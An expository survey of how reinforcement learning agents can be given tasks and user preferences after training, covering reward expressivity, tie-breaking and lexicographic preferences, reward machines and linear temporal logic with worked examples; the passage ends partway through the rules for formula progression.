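# Giving Reinforcement Learning Agents Tasks at Run Time and Telling Them User Preferences

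## What it means to give a trained agent a task or a preference

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called a reward after each step, and gradually changes its behaviour to increase the total. Normally an engineer writes the reward rule before training starts, and the trained agent does only the task that the rule rewarded. *Symbolic Plans as High-Level Instructions for Reinforcement Learning* (Illanes, Yan and colleagues, 2020) points out that an engineer who has trained an agent on task A and now wants it to do task B must write a second reward rule, and the agent must learn B from scratch.

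Research on "taskable" agents tries to remove that step, so that a user can name a new goal after training. *Symbolic Planning and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Illanes, Yan and colleagues) calls an agent taskable when it can achieve a variety of goals and there is a simple way to specify them. *Towards customizable reinforcement learning agents* (Soni, Thakur and colleagues, 2022) addresses a different problem, which is that an agent may complete its task in a way its user dislikes. The paper's system, PRESCA, lets the user say how the task should be done.

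The usual, somewhat rough contrast is that one line of work is about what the agent does and the other is about how it does it. When Soni and colleagues compare their system, PRESCA, with taskable agents, they stress a different point, that earlier systems must be given every relevant term in advance, while PRESCA can learn a missing term from the user. "At run time" and "preference" also each have several meanings in this literature, so two papers can use the same word for quite different arrangements.

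### The ladder world

Soni and colleagues illustrate and test their system in a seven-by-seven grid world, which they adapted from an earlier two-dimensional imitation of Minecraft. The agent has to drop a ladder at a target called the docker. It can turn left or right, move forward, pick up an object, use a crafting station, do nothing, or drop the ladder when it is next to the docker and facing it.

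The map has no finished ladder, but the agent can get one in two ways. It can pick up a plank and craft a ladder at the crafting station, or it can walk into a storage area, pick up a broken ladder, and repair it at the same station. Both routes end with a ladder at the docker.

A user watching the agent wants it to stay out of the storage area. The user cannot express this through the goal alone, because both routes achieve it, and the designers set the rewards so that an agent trained on them alone takes the route through storage. The user also cannot point to the storage area in the agent's input, because the agent may work from an encoding, such as an image turned into numbers, in which nothing is labelled "storage area".

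### States, rewards and concepts

The basic terms of reinforcement learning are few, and the ladder world has an instance of each.

| Term | Meaning | Notation | In the ladder world |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | The situation at one step | $s \in S$ | Where the agent and the objects are, and what the agent carries |
| Action | Something the agent can do in a state | $a \in A$ | Turn left |
| Policy | The rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state | $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of $a$ in $s$ | At the crafting station with a plank, craft |
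| Reward function | The number the agent receives for each step | $r(s, a, s')$, where $s'$ is the next state | A payment for dropping the ladder at the docker |
| Discount | A factor that shrinks later rewards | $\gamma$, from 0 to 1 | At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward three steps away counts for 0.729 of its size |
| Return | The discounted sum of all rewards | $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$ | What one whole delivery earns |

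Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over any randomness in the agent's choices and the environment's responses. Researchers call this setup a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and action.

These definitions don't guarantee that the best policy reaches the user's intended goal. Illanes and colleagues describe two ways it can fail. If the agent can earn positive rewards along the way, it may keep collecting them and never finish. If all rewards are penalties and the discount is below 1, it may keep incurring a small penalty forever to avoid a large one on the way to the goal.

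Users talk about properties such as being in the storage area or having a ladder, rather than about states. A concept is a named property that is true or false in each state (logicians call it an atomic proposition). The ladder world has concepts such as *in_storage_area*, *has_broken_ladder*, *has_ladder* and *ladder_at_docker*. To use a concept, the agent also needs a grounding, a function that computes from the agent's input whether the concept is true. The concepts with a grounding form the agent's vocabulary, which limits what a user can ask for.

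Groundings can be represented in two equivalent ways. Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, use a single labelling function, $L: S \to 2^{AP}$, which takes a state and returns the set of concepts true in it, as do Illanes and colleagues. PRESCA, from Soni and colleagues, uses a separate yes-or-no function for each concept. The more important difference is where the groundings come from. The two papers that use a labelling function take it as given. Soni and colleagues assume accurate groundings only for a starting vocabulary, and train a classifier on the user's answers when a request needs a new concept. If the classifier is wrong, the agent avoids the states that the classifier marks as storage, which are not necessarily the ones the user meant.

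A concept describes a single moment, but many requests depend on the past, such as "first get a ladder, then go to the docker". An automaton can keep track of that past. It has a finite set of memory states and rules for moving between them as concepts become true. The smallest useful automaton has two states, "has not yet been in the storage area" and "has been in the storage area", and one rule, which moves it from the first to the second when *in_storage_area* becomes true. Soni and colleagues propose this kind of two-state automaton, which they call a flag, for a user who wants the agent to visit a place rather than avoid it. Jackermeier and colleagues build larger automata from formulas, and their policy takes the automaton's current memory state into account when it picks an action.

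### Three meanings of "at run time"

Run time is the period after the main training, when a user gives the agent something to do. The amount of learning that still happens during this period varies greatly.

At one extreme, the agent carries out a new request zero-shot, meaning without any further learning, so the network's parameters stay the same. Jackermeier and colleagues train a single policy on many randomly drawn sequences of subgoals. A user then supplies a logical formula that the policy was not trained on. A program turns the formula into an automaton and lists the ways of satisfying it. The system uses an estimate learned during training to choose the way most likely to succeed from the current state, and the policy starts to act.

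A zero-shot method can still do work between the request and the first action. *Inference-Time Robot Behavior Steering through Physically-Aware Reconfiguration of Task-Structure* (Pan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) keeps a robot's low-level controller frozen but rebuilds the layer above it for every request. The method replays stored demonstrations, discards those that violate the request, and passes the controller only actions from the rest. The robot needs no retraining, but it does need a store of suitable demonstrations, and a request can succeed only if recombining the demonstrated movements is enough to carry it out.

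A middle course is to train skills in advance and then add a short period of learning for each new task. A skill is a policy for one short piece of behaviour, with a condition for stopping. In the experiments of Illanes and colleagues, the skills carry over from task to task, but the controller that chooses among them is trained from scratch each time. On the last of four tasks in a simulated office, their main method converged after 70,000 training steps to a policy that typically took 10 more steps than the optimum to complete the task. Ordinary reinforcement learning reached the optimum on the same task but needed 3,850,000 training steps. Part of this difference arises because the skills had already been trained on the three earlier tasks.

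PRESCA is at the opposite extreme from zero-shot. The user states a preference, the system learns the missing concept if there is one, and only then does the agent's training take the preference into account. The word "online" in the paper's subtitle means that the vocabulary grows while users are talking to the system, not that a finished policy changes its behaviour on request. *Relative Behavioral Attributes* (Guan, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2022) also trains the agent after the user has spoken, but in rounds. In each round, the agent shows a clip of its behaviour, the user asks for more or less of some quality, and the system adjusts the reward and updates the policy. They repeat this until the user is satisfied, which takes about ten pieces of feedback. The paper adds that ready-made low-level controllers can speed up the updates, which would bring the method closer to the middle course.

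These differences make success rates hard to compare. An agent that retrains for each request can be optimized for that request alone, while a zero-shot agent must be trained in advance for every request it might receive. A somewhat lower score from a zero-shot agent may well be the better result.

### Four meanings of "preference"

In decision theory, a preference is an ordering in which one outcome is better than another or just as good. Abel and Ho (2026) apply this idea to reinforcement learning in *The syntax and semantics of goals*. They treat a reward function as notation for an ordering of policies, so a reward of 7 has no meaning by itself. They cite von Neumann and Morgenstern's classical result that the numerical scores representing a well-behaved ordering of outcomes are fixed only up to scale and starting point. For example, doubling every score and adding 3 doesn't change which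 outcome is better.

In this sense, a task is a rather crude kind of preference. "Deliver the ladder" divides all policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones, without ranking the policies within either group. Abel and Ho discuss such orderings, which they call sets of acceptable policies. The formal definitions in the next section use this idea of a preference as an ordering.

PRESCA's users have narrower preferences about how a task is done, such as staying out of the storage area. Guan and colleagues give the example of a household robot that should walk more softly and take smaller steps at night. Several recent systems reward the task and the manner of doing it separately. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026) tells a language model that a programmer has already written the task reward, and instructs it to write an additional reward that reflects the user's preference.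 *From Correctness to Preference* (2026) divides the reward into one part for general quality, including whether the task was completed, and another for how well the behaviour suits the particular user.

Researchers differ on what counts as a task and what counts as a preference. Pan and colleagues call every request to their robot a preference, including "Put the can into the shelf". Most other researchers would call that a task because it names a destination. Conversely, one of the test tasks of Jackermeier and colleagues is to pick up a crate and place it in a certain region without putting it down on the way. The last requirement is about how to do the task, but the task formula includes it like any other requirement.

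A rough check is to delete one half of the request and see what remains. Without the wish about storage, the ladder world still has a complete task. Without the ladder task, an agent that starts outside the storage area can satisfy the wish by standing still. Preferences about manner usually depend on a task in this way, but the preference about the can on the shelf does not. The later sections on concepts the agent has to learn, requests in ordinary language, and testing use this meaning, as does the comparison of one request written both ways.

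Engineers also use "preference" for the weight a user puts on each of several objectives. The total reward is then a sum such as $r = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2$, and the user's preference is the choice of $w_1$ and $w_2$. Guan and colleagues mention a reward of this form, the default for a simulated humanoid in a standard benchmark, which combines factors such as speed and the force of the movements. In the ladder world, $r_1$ might reward a quick delivery and $r_2$ keeping out of storage. If the only plank lies in a far corner, the weights determine whether the agent makes the detour to fetch it or takes the shortcut through storage. A user who would never accept the shortcut has a hard constraint in mind, a condition that must hold whatever the gain elsewhere, and a modest weight on $r_2$ misstates what they want. Weights are covered in a separate section, with attribute levels and rankings.

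Finally, in the largest body of work with "preference" in its name, the word refers to a piece of training data. A person watches two clips of behaviour and marks the better one. *PrefO2O* (2026) defines a clip $\sigma$ as a short run of states and actions, and lets the label take three values: the first clip is better, the second is better, or the person is indifferent. The system then fits a reward function to many such labels. It assumes that the chance of a person choosing clip A over clip B depends on the total reward $R$ that the function assigns to each:

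$$P(\sigma_A \succ \sigma_B) = \frac{e^{R(\sigma_A)}}{e^{R(\sigma_A)} + e^{R(\sigma_B)}}$$

In the Bradley–Terry model, two clips with equal total reward are equally likely to be chosen. If clip A's total is one unit higher, it has about a 73% chance of being chosen. Training adjusts the reward function until its predicted choices match the recorded ones as closely as possible.

A comparison label is therefore only weak evidence about an ordering, since each label records the answer to a single question. Users can still express how they want a task done through such labels. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) starts from a short task description such as "pick up the cup", treats it as too little to determine the reward, and uses comparisons to learn the finer distinctions that users care about. A person may add a reason to the label, for instance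 that the better clip avoids collisions. A user of the ladder world could convey the storage rule the same way, by marking down every clip in which the agent walks into the green area, but Soni and colleagues object that this is needless work for someone who can put the preference into words. Guan and colleagues estimate that each task usually requires hundreds of labels. Comparison labels appear again in the discussion of attribute levels, both as a rival method and as the source of the rankings from which a system learns what "softer" means.

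## Formal definitions of tasks and preferences

An engineer who writes a reward function decides both what the agent should do and which rewards will get it to do that. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) separates these decisions with a thought experiment. Alice has a task in mind and can convey it to Bob, a learning agent, only by choosing a reward function. The task then needs its own definition, separate from the reward function, so that one can ask whether any reward function can express it.

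### Three definitions of a task

Abel and colleagues consider "reach the goal as fast as possible" an inadequate task definition because it treats all failures alike. In a grid world with a goal square and a fire square, an agent that never leaves the start and an agent that walks straight into the fire both miss the goal, but Alice presumably minds the fire more. Abel and colleagues offer three richer definitions. Two use a partial order, which is a ranking that may leave some pairs unranked. One of these two ranks trajectories, which are records of the states and actions in a single run.

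| Definition | What Alice supplies | In the ladder world |
|---|---|---|
| Set of acceptable policies | A non-empty set of policies | Both routes to a ladder are acceptable, and any policy that fails to deliver is not |
| Policy order | A partial order over policies | The plank route ranks above the storage route, which ranks above not delivering |
| Trajectory order | A partial order over trajectories of a fixed length | A run that delivers without entering storage ranks above a run that delivers after entering it |

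When a task is defined as a set of acceptable policies, the user can still have a preference among them if the set has more than one member. In the ladder world, a user who wants the agent to stay out of storage is choosing within the set. A policy order already includes that choice. The ranking in the table puts the plank route first, without separating the task from the preference. Trajectory orders also combine the two, and Abel and colleagues introduce them so that Alice can include the details of how Bob reaches a goal.

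Much also depends on what it means for a reward function to fit a set of acceptable policies. Write $V^{\pi}(s_0)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ from the start state. The strict criterion is that all acceptable policies $\pi_g$ and $\pi_{g'}$ have equal value and every other policy $\pi_b$ has less:

$$V^{\pi_g}(s_0) = V^{\pi_{g'}}(s_0) > V^{\pi_b}(s_0)$$

The looser criterion requires only that every acceptable policy score higher than every unacceptable one. The strict criterion also requires all acceptable policies to score equally, which leaves the user's preference to decide between them. Without that requirement, the reward function may rank the acceptable policies in an order that nobody asked for, and a reward-maximising agent will follow that order.

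"Task" and "preference" can refer to the same formal object. *Specifying Behavior Preference with Tiered Reward Functions* starts from a partial order over policies, which ranks a policy higher if it reaches good states sooner and more reliably and stays out of bad states longer. The paper calls this order a "behavior preference", though Abel and colleagues would call it a task.

Researchers in automated planning, where a program works out a sequence of actions in advance, usually distinguish goals from preferences. In an example from *Planning with Preferences using Logic Programming*, the user's goal is to be at school with a coffee. A preference about time favours the plan with a taxi and a preference about cost favours walking, but both plans achieve the goal. *On Planning with Preferences in HTN* (2009) makes a similar distinction, treating a plan that breaks a constraint as invalid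 and a plan that doesn't satisfy a preference as valid but less desirable.

Partial orders raise a further difficulty because they can leave pairs unranked, whereas any two totals of a single-number reward can be compared. Abel and colleagues avoid the problem by checking only the pairs that Alice ranked. *Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) lets a person answer that two trajectories are incomparable, and infers a reward with several dimensions instead of one.

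### A task that no reward function fits

The main negative result of Abel and colleagues is that, under each of the three definitions, some tasks cannot be expressed by any Markov reward function, meaning one that depends only on the current step. Their proof uses an example with two states and two actions, where the acceptable policies are those that take a different action in each state.

A courier makes the example concrete. The trip has two legs, and on each leg the courier can take the road or the footpath. The courier's state records only which leg this is. Alice wants one leg by road and one by footpath, in either order. Let $r_1$ and $f_1$ be the rewards for road and footpath on the first leg, and $r_2$ and $f_2$ those on the second. With discount $\gamma$, the four policies have these returns:

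| Policy | Acceptable? | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Road, then footpath | Yes | $r_1 + \gamma f_2$ |
| Footpath, then road | Yes | $f_1 + \gamma r_2$ |
| Road, then road | No | $r_1 + \gamma r_2$ |
| Footpath, then footpath | No | $f_1 + \gamma f_2$ |

The two acceptable returns add up to $r_1 + f_1 + \gamma(r_2 + f_2)$, and so do the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable policies have return $v$, the unacceptable returns add up to $2v$, so at least one of them is $v$ or more, whatever the four rewards are. The looser criterion fails too, because two numbers can't both exceed two others with the same sum.

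The same identity shows that a set of acceptable policies can meet the looser criterion but not the strict one. Suppose Alice accepts every policy except taking the footpath twice. A reward of 1 for each leg by road and 0 for each by footpath gives all three acceptable policies a higher return than the fourth, so it meets the looser criterion. No reward can meet the strict one, because if the three acceptable policies all have return $v$, the identity implies that the fourth does too.

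Adding memory to the state solves the courier's problem. If the state also records how the courier made the first leg, the reward on the second leg can depend on it, so Alice can reward the courier for switching. An automaton like those described earlier can keep this record. Abel and colleagues keep to Markov rewards partly because a reward that depends on the whole history is harder to learn from, since the number of possible histories grows so quickly with their length.

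Such tasks don't seem to be rare. Abel and colleagues tested small random environments, mostly with four states and three actions, and drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no reward function that fitted them. The share of sets with a fitting reward function fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Abel and colleagues also give an efficient linear programming algorithm that finds a fitting reward function for a finite environment or reports that there is none.

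A related result matters more for agents that receive tasks after training. A task can have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but no single one that works in all of them, so Alice needs to know which environment Bob will act in.

### Preference as a tie-breaker

In the undated poster *Preference is a Tie-Breaker, A New Definition for Reinforcement Learning*, Tripathi, Cao and Hayes try to define exactly where a task ends and preference begins. They observe that the task's reward function often completely determines the best behaviour, leaving nothing to prefer. Under their definition, preference can exist only between options with equal expected reward, so someone who picks an option with a lower expected reward is behaving suboptimally rather than expressing a preference.

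Applying the definition means comparing the true reward function with a second one, $R_{\text{Human}}$, inferred from a person's behaviour. The inference assumes that the person considered their choice as good as the optimum. If the two reward functions are identical, the robot can adopt the person's policy without trouble. If they differ but the person's policy meets a baseline for success, the preference is admissible. If the policy falls below the baseline, the preference is inadmissible and the robot should not adapt to it.

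The admissible case does not fit the definition neatly, because the person's policy may earn less reward than an optimal one. Tripathi and colleagues include it by treating options as tied when a person considers them close enough, such as \$1,000,000 and \$1,000,001.

*Breaking the Tie*, a master's thesis (Tripathi, 2023), uses two coffee shops on the way to work as an example of a preference breaking a tie. The shops are equally far away, but shop A plays loud music, so someone who wants a calm morning goes to shop B. If shop B is a detour and the person still goes there, Tripathi interprets this as the person perceiving the two options as equivalent. The preference becomes unreasonable if the detour is very long, but it is difficult to say at what point that happens.

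Tripathi uses a threshold on the task return. She runs the optimal policy many times in an environment with some randomness and sets the threshold so that 95% of the runs fall within it. In a five-by-five grid game with a final reward of 20, a bonus of 1 and a trap with a penalty of 3, a simulated user who skipped the bonus passed, and one who fell into the trap failed. A third user took a longer path but collected both rewards. That policy's returns overlapped only partly with the optimal policy's, and Tripathi kept only the runs within the threshold.

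The tie-breaker idea doesn't cope well with a person who knowingly accepts a slower route. Under the strict version, this choice is an error. Under the looser version, the person sees no difference between the routes. But the thesis also assumes that people have complete knowledge of the environment, and a person can know that B takes five minutes longer and willingly trade that time for quiet. Perceived ties also aren't transitive. If every five-minute difference counts as a tie, then eight such steps connect a direct route with one that takes forty minutes longer, and nobody would call those two routes equal.

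The threshold admits some slower routes, but the range of returns it allows depends on how much luck affects the optimal policy, when it should depend on how much delay a person will accept for a quiet coffee. In an environment without randomness, every run of a deterministic optimal policy earns the same return, so the range shrinks to a point and even a one-minute detour is inadmissible.

### Four rules for combining a task with a preference

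A user who accepts some loss on the task needs a different rule from a user who accepts none. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected task return of a policy and $K(\pi)$ its expected score on the preference. Tie-breaking ranks policy $\pi$ above $\pi'$ when

$$J(\pi) > J(\pi'), \quad \text{or} \quad J(\pi) = J(\pi') \ \text{and} \ K(\pi) > K(\pi')$$

Mathematicians call this a lexicographic order, because dictionaries order words the same way, by the first letter that differs. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) give the practical example of prioritizing reaching a goal over saving time. They stress that the rule is severe, since the slightest gain on the first objective outweighs any gain on the second.

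To compare this rule with the others, suppose there are three coffee shops. The task return is lower for longer trips, and the preference score measures calm. The numbers are invented.

| Route | Task return $J$ | Calm $K$ |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 10 | 0 |
| Middle | 8 | 4 |
| Quiet | 6 | 10 |

The agent must pick one route and stick to it.

| Rule | Formula | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
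| Tie-breaking | Maximise $J$, then $K$ among the policies with the highest $J$ | None needed | Direct |
| Hard constraint | Maximise $J$ subject to $K \ge k$ | $k = 9$ | Quiet |
| Weighted sum | Maximise $J + wK$ | $w = 0.3$ | Direct (10, against 9.2 and 9) |
| Weighted sum | Maximise $J + wK$ | $w = 0.5$ | Quiet (11, against 10 and 10) |
| Threshold on task return | Maximise $K$ subject to $J \ge b$ | $b = 8$ | Middle |

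Tie-breaking selects Direct whatever the calm scores are, because no two routes tie. The weighted sum switches from Direct to Quiet at $w = 0.4$ and never selects Middle, because Middle beats Direct only if $w$ is above 0.5 and beats Quiet only if $w$ is below one third. A user who says "as calm as possible, but I won't go below 8" has a clear preference, but no weight reproduces it for these routes.

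Much of the disagreement disappears if the routes tie on task return. If Middle's task return were 10, tie-breaking, both weighted sums and the threshold would all select Middle. Only the constraint $k = 9$ would still select Quiet, because it excludes Middle whatever its task return.

Randomisation complicates the hard constraint. With the original numbers and $k = 4$, an agent that chooses its route at random, taking Direct on 60% of days and Quiet on 40%, has an average calm of exactly 4 and an average return of 8.4, which beats the 8 that Middle earns. The agent therefore satisfies the constraint even though it spends most mornings at the loud shop. A user who means "never" has to impose the condition on every run rather than on the average.

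### What a preference term does to the reward

The weighted sum is the easiest rule to train with, because $J + wK$ is again an expected return and any ordinary algorithm can maximise it. A penalty for entering storage in the ladder world would be a term of this kind. Wu, Kang and Yin (2026), in *IncentRL*, analyse how much such a term can disturb the task. Their agent receives

$$r_\beta(s,a) = r(s,a) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid s,a)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

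where $p$ is the distribution of outcomes that goes with an action, $q$ is the distribution the designer would like, and $\beta$ is the weight. The symbol $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when $p$ and $q$ agree and grows as they come apart.

One of their examples has a single decision between two actions that both earn a task reward of 1. The divergence is about 0.29 for the first action and 1.39 for the second. Both actions are optimal without the extra term, but adding it makes the second strictly worse for every positive $\beta$. This breaks the tie without losing any task reward, which is the intended effect if preferences are meant to break ties. But if someone added the term only to speed up learning and wanted both actions to remain optimal, it changes the set of optimal policies without warning.

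When the options don't tie, the size of the weight $\beta$ matters. Wu and colleagues show that if the divergence never exceeds $C_{\max}$, the optimal policy for the new reward loses at most $\beta C_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ of task return. With $\beta = 0.01$, $C_{\max} = 1.39$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, that is about 0.14. If the best action in every state leads the runner-up by more than this bound, the optimal policy doesn't change. In another of their examples, one action has a task reward of 1 and a divergence of 1.39, while the other has a task reward of 0 and matches the designer's wish exactly. The agent switches to the second action at $\beta \approx 0.72$.

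At very large weights the priorities reverse. In the limit, the agent minimises the total divergence and uses the task reward only to choose among the policies that achieve the minimum.

Wu and colleagues' experiment uses "preference" in yet another way. The agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a target, and the designer's preference is for being near the target. This preference is a hint about how to do the task, not something anyone wants for its own sake, and it can be a bad hint when the way to the key leads away from the target. After two million training steps, the average success rate was 98% with $\beta = 0.01$ and 90.5% without the term. Each average is over three training runs, and they call the comparison descriptive.

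### Preferences that no reward function expresses

A small weight can reproduce tie-breaking on a given menu of options, but no weight can do so for every lottery over them. In the version of the coffee example where Middle and Direct both have a return of 10, tie-breaking ranks Middle first, then Direct, then Quiet. If a single number measured the worth of each, some lottery between Middle and Quiet would be as good as Direct, but no such lottery exists. Any chance of Quiet pulls the average return below 10 and makes the lottery worse than Direct, while a lottery with no chance of Quiet is just Middle, which is better than Direct. With $w = 0.1$, for example, a lottery that gives Middle 90% of the time and Quiet 10% of the time totals 10.06 and beats Direct's 10, but tie-breaking ranks it below Direct because its task return is only 9.6.

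The missing lottery violates continuity, one of the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Shakerinava and colleagues build on Hausner's 1954 proof that when the other axioms hold but continuity doesn't, expected utility can still represent the preferences, with each utility being a list of numbers compared in lexicographic order.

Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023) prove in *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* that an agent can often act optimally on a preference that no reward expresses. They define a direct preference process, which consists of an environment and a ranking of probability distributions over trajectories, but no reward function. A policy is optimal if no other policy does better from any history that can occur.

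Their theorem assumes that the ranking covers every pair, is transitive, and is consistent. Consistency means that if $B$ is at least as good as $A$, then $B$ remains at least as good when both are replaced by the same outcome $C$ with the same probability. Under these conditions, a deterministic optimal policy exists. A policy is optimal if, at every history that can occur, changing one action and then returning to the policy would not improve the result. The proof covers runs of bounded length with finitely many actions and observations, and it doesn't show how an agent would learn such a policy.

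Tie-breaking meets the three conditions, so the strict version of Tripathi and colleagues' definition is a coherent objective even though no reward function captures it. The courier's task became expressible once the state recorded the first leg, but memory doesn't help here because Colaço Carr and colleagues rule out even rewards that depend on the entire history.

Another of their examples resembles the preferences of a user who says an event must "never" happen. Every plan with some chance of the unacceptable event ranks below every plan with none, and the risky plans are ranked only by how likely the event is. This ranking also has an optimal policy but cannot be expressed by a reward function. Unlike a constraint alone, it gives the agent a way to choose when every available plan carries some risk.

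If a preference ranking covers every pair and is transitive but not consistent, there may be no single policy that is optimal at every moment. Colaço Carr and colleagues construct such a ranking, in which the best plan at the outset avoids a certain action, but the best continuation after a particular first observation is to take it.

The threshold rule can cause the same kind of reversal. Suppose the user insists on an average return of at least 8, with the original three routes, and roadworks force the agent onto Quiet half the time. Before the agent knows whether the road is open, it can average 8 only by planning to take Direct whenever it is, since planning on Middle averages 7. Once the agent finds the road open, Middle meets the threshold by itself and is calmer, so the agent has reason to drop its plan. The user would have to say whether the threshold applies to the average over all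 mornings or to the choice on each one.

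## Tasks given as symbolic goals, plans and temporal-logic formulas

The user of a taskable agent writes a short specification, such as a goal condition or a logical formula, and a program converts it into either a reward or an input to the policy. These systems differ mainly in how much more training the agent needs after the user writes the specification.

### From a goal to a reward machine

Illanes and colleagues test their taskable agent in a simulated office, a grid with coffee machines, a mail room, an office that receives deliveries, four marked locations, and furniture the agent must not step on. Suppose the user wants both coffee and mail delivered.

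Before any user arrives, a person writes a planning model of the environment. The model lists properties, such as *have-coffee* and *delivered-coffee*, and high-level actions with preconditions and effects. Illanes and colleagues write out two of the actions on their paper's poster. *Get-coffee* has no precondition and makes *have-coffee* true. *Deliver-coffee* requires *have-coffee*, makes *delivered-coffee* true and makes *have-coffee* false again. Each action also has an observation that marks its completion, which is the coffee machine for *get-coffee* and the office for *deliver-coffee*. The agent can't perceive whether it is carrying coffee, so the model has to track that.

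The system then trains a skill for each planning action. The skill takes the agent to a place where it makes the observation associated with that action. Actions with the same observation share a skill, so the agent uses the same skill to walk to the office whether it is delivering coffee or mail. This pretraining is short, and the system also uses experience from practising one skill to update all the others.

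When the user states the goal, Fast Downward, a standard planning program, finds a sequence of actions that achieves it: get the coffee, get the mail, deliver the coffee, deliver the mail. Following this order wastes steps if the agent starts next to the mail room. A second program therefore converts the sequence into a partial-order plan, which fixes the order of two actions only if one must come before the other. The agent must get each item before delivering it, so six of the 24 possible orders of the four actions are allowed.

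The system next turns the plan into a reward machine, an automaton that gives rewards on its transitions. *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) introduced these machines. In Illanes and colleagues' version, each memory state is the set of planning actions that the agent has completed. Coffee and mail can each be waiting, in hand or delivered, so the example needs nine memory states. The machine gives a reward of 1 when the agent completes the last of the four actions and 0 on every other transition.

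An agent that reaches the office with both items makes an observation that fits either delivery, but the machine can add only one action at a time. Illanes and colleagues let the program choose arbitrarily which delivery to count, since both orders are valid. Their planning model for the office also has a separate action for delivering both items together.

Finally, a controller learns which skill to use when. It can choose only skills that can advance the reward machine. At the start, it can send the agent for coffee or mail, but not to the office or a marked location. Once the agent has the coffee, the controller can send it to the office. The controller learns by Q-learning, which estimates the return of each choice in each state and corrects the estimates from experience.

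The controller starts from scratch on every new goal, so the agent still has to learn after the user has stated the task.

### How much training the plan saves

Illanes and colleagues tested six goals in the office, each from ten random starting positions, for 60 tasks. Their other environment is a grid world modelled on Minecraft, where the agent collects raw materials and combines them into planks, tools and other goods. There they used ten maps, ten goals and four starting positions for each map and goal pair, for 400 tasks. Typical goals were "build a bridge" and "have a hammer and a pickaxe".

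The experiments compared the restricted controller with two simpler ways of using the same skills. A naive agent follows the sequential plan in its fixed order. Its performance levelled off quickly because it cannot learn to choose a different order. A standard hierarchical agent receives reward from the same kind of machine but may choose any skill at any time. It needed up to about ten times as many training steps to match the naive agent. The restricted controller did clearly better than both, even at the end of training (50,000 steps in the office and 500,000 in the Minecraft world).

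Illanes and colleagues report in their 2020 paper that their approach converges to near-optimal solutions. They scored each run relative to the best result that any method reached on the same task, so the scores don't show how far the best agent was from optimal. Any system that combines already-learned skills will probably lose some performance. For example, the skill for getting coffee leads to the nearest coffee machine, even when another is on the way to the office. Toro Icarte and colleagues avoid this problem by learning a separate policy for each part of the reward machine, all at once. They prove that their algorithm converges to an optimal policy when the agent can store its estimates in a table. But their approach has to learn the policies for a particular reward machine, so it is less convenient than using ready-made skills.

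Plans are also a poor way to express what must never happen. In the ladder world, an engineer could add a property *visited-storage* to the planning model, and the user could require it to be false at the end. The planner would then choose the plank. But the skill for fetching the plank might still pass through the storage area, and the reward would not change, because the machine ignores every observation that doesn't advance the plan. To rule this out, the user needs a language that can refer to every step.

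### Linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic, or LTL, is such a language. Amir Pnueli proposed it in 1977 for reasoning about computer programs. A formula combines concepts using the connectives "and" ($\wedge$), "or" ($\vee$), "not" ($\neg$) and "if … then" ($\to$), and operators that refer to time.

| Formula | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathsf{X}\,p$ | $p$ is true at the next step | The agent has a ladder one step from now |
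| $\mathsf{F}\,p$ | $p$ is true now or at some later step | The ladder gets to the docker eventually |
| $\mathsf{G}\,p$ | $p$ is true at every step from now on | With $p = \neg$*in_storage_area*, the agent never enters storage |
| $p\ \mathsf{U}\ q$ | $q$ becomes true at some step, and $p$ is true at every step before it | The agent stays out of storage until the ladder is at the docker |
| $\mathsf{F}(p \wedge \mathsf{F}\,q)$ | $p$ becomes true, and then $q$ | The agent gets a ladder and then delivers it |
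| $\mathsf{GF}\,p$ | $p$ becomes true again and again without end | A patrol keeps returning to the gate |
| $\mathsf{FG}\,p$ | From some step on, $p$ stays true forever | The agent ends up at its charging station and stays there |

Operators can be nested and combined freely. *LTL2Action* (Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a household agent that must open the living-room window but stay out of that room until the stove is off. The instruction becomes $\mathsf{F}\,\textit{window\_open} \wedge (\neg\textit{in\_living\_room}\ \mathsf{U}\ \textit{stove\_off})$. Users who don't write logic need a program that translates sentences into such formulas.

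The instruction "deliver the ladder and stay out of storage" could be written as $\mathsf{F}\,l \wedge \mathsf{G}\,\neg s$ or as $\neg s\ \mathsf{U}\ l$, where $l$ means the ladder is at the docker and $s$ means the agent is in storage. The first formula forbids storage forever, while the second forbids it only until the agent has delivered the ladder. Only the second can be known to hold after finitely many steps, because an agent that has delivered the ladder could still violate the first by entering storage later.

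### From a formula to an automaton

A program can follow an agent's progress by rewriting the formula after every step, so that it always describes what remains to be done. Logicians call this progression. Let $\sigma$ be the set of concepts true at the current step. A concept $p$ progresses to true if it is in $\sigma$ and to false otherwise. "And", "or" and "not" carry over unchanged, and the main temporal rules are:

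$$\mathrm{prog}(\sigma, \mathsf{F}\,\varphi) = \mathrm{prog}(\sigma,\varphi) \vee \mathsf{F}\,\varphi$$

$$\mathrm{prog}(\sigma, \mathsf{G}\,\varphi) = \mathrm{prog}(\sigma,\varphi) \wedge \mathsf{G}\,\varphi$$

$$\mathrm{prog}(\sigma, \varphi\ \mathsf{U}\ \psi) = \mathrm{prog}(\sigma,\psi) \vee \big(\mathrm{prog}(\sigma,\varphi) \wedge (\varphi\ \mathsf{U}\ \psi)\big)$$

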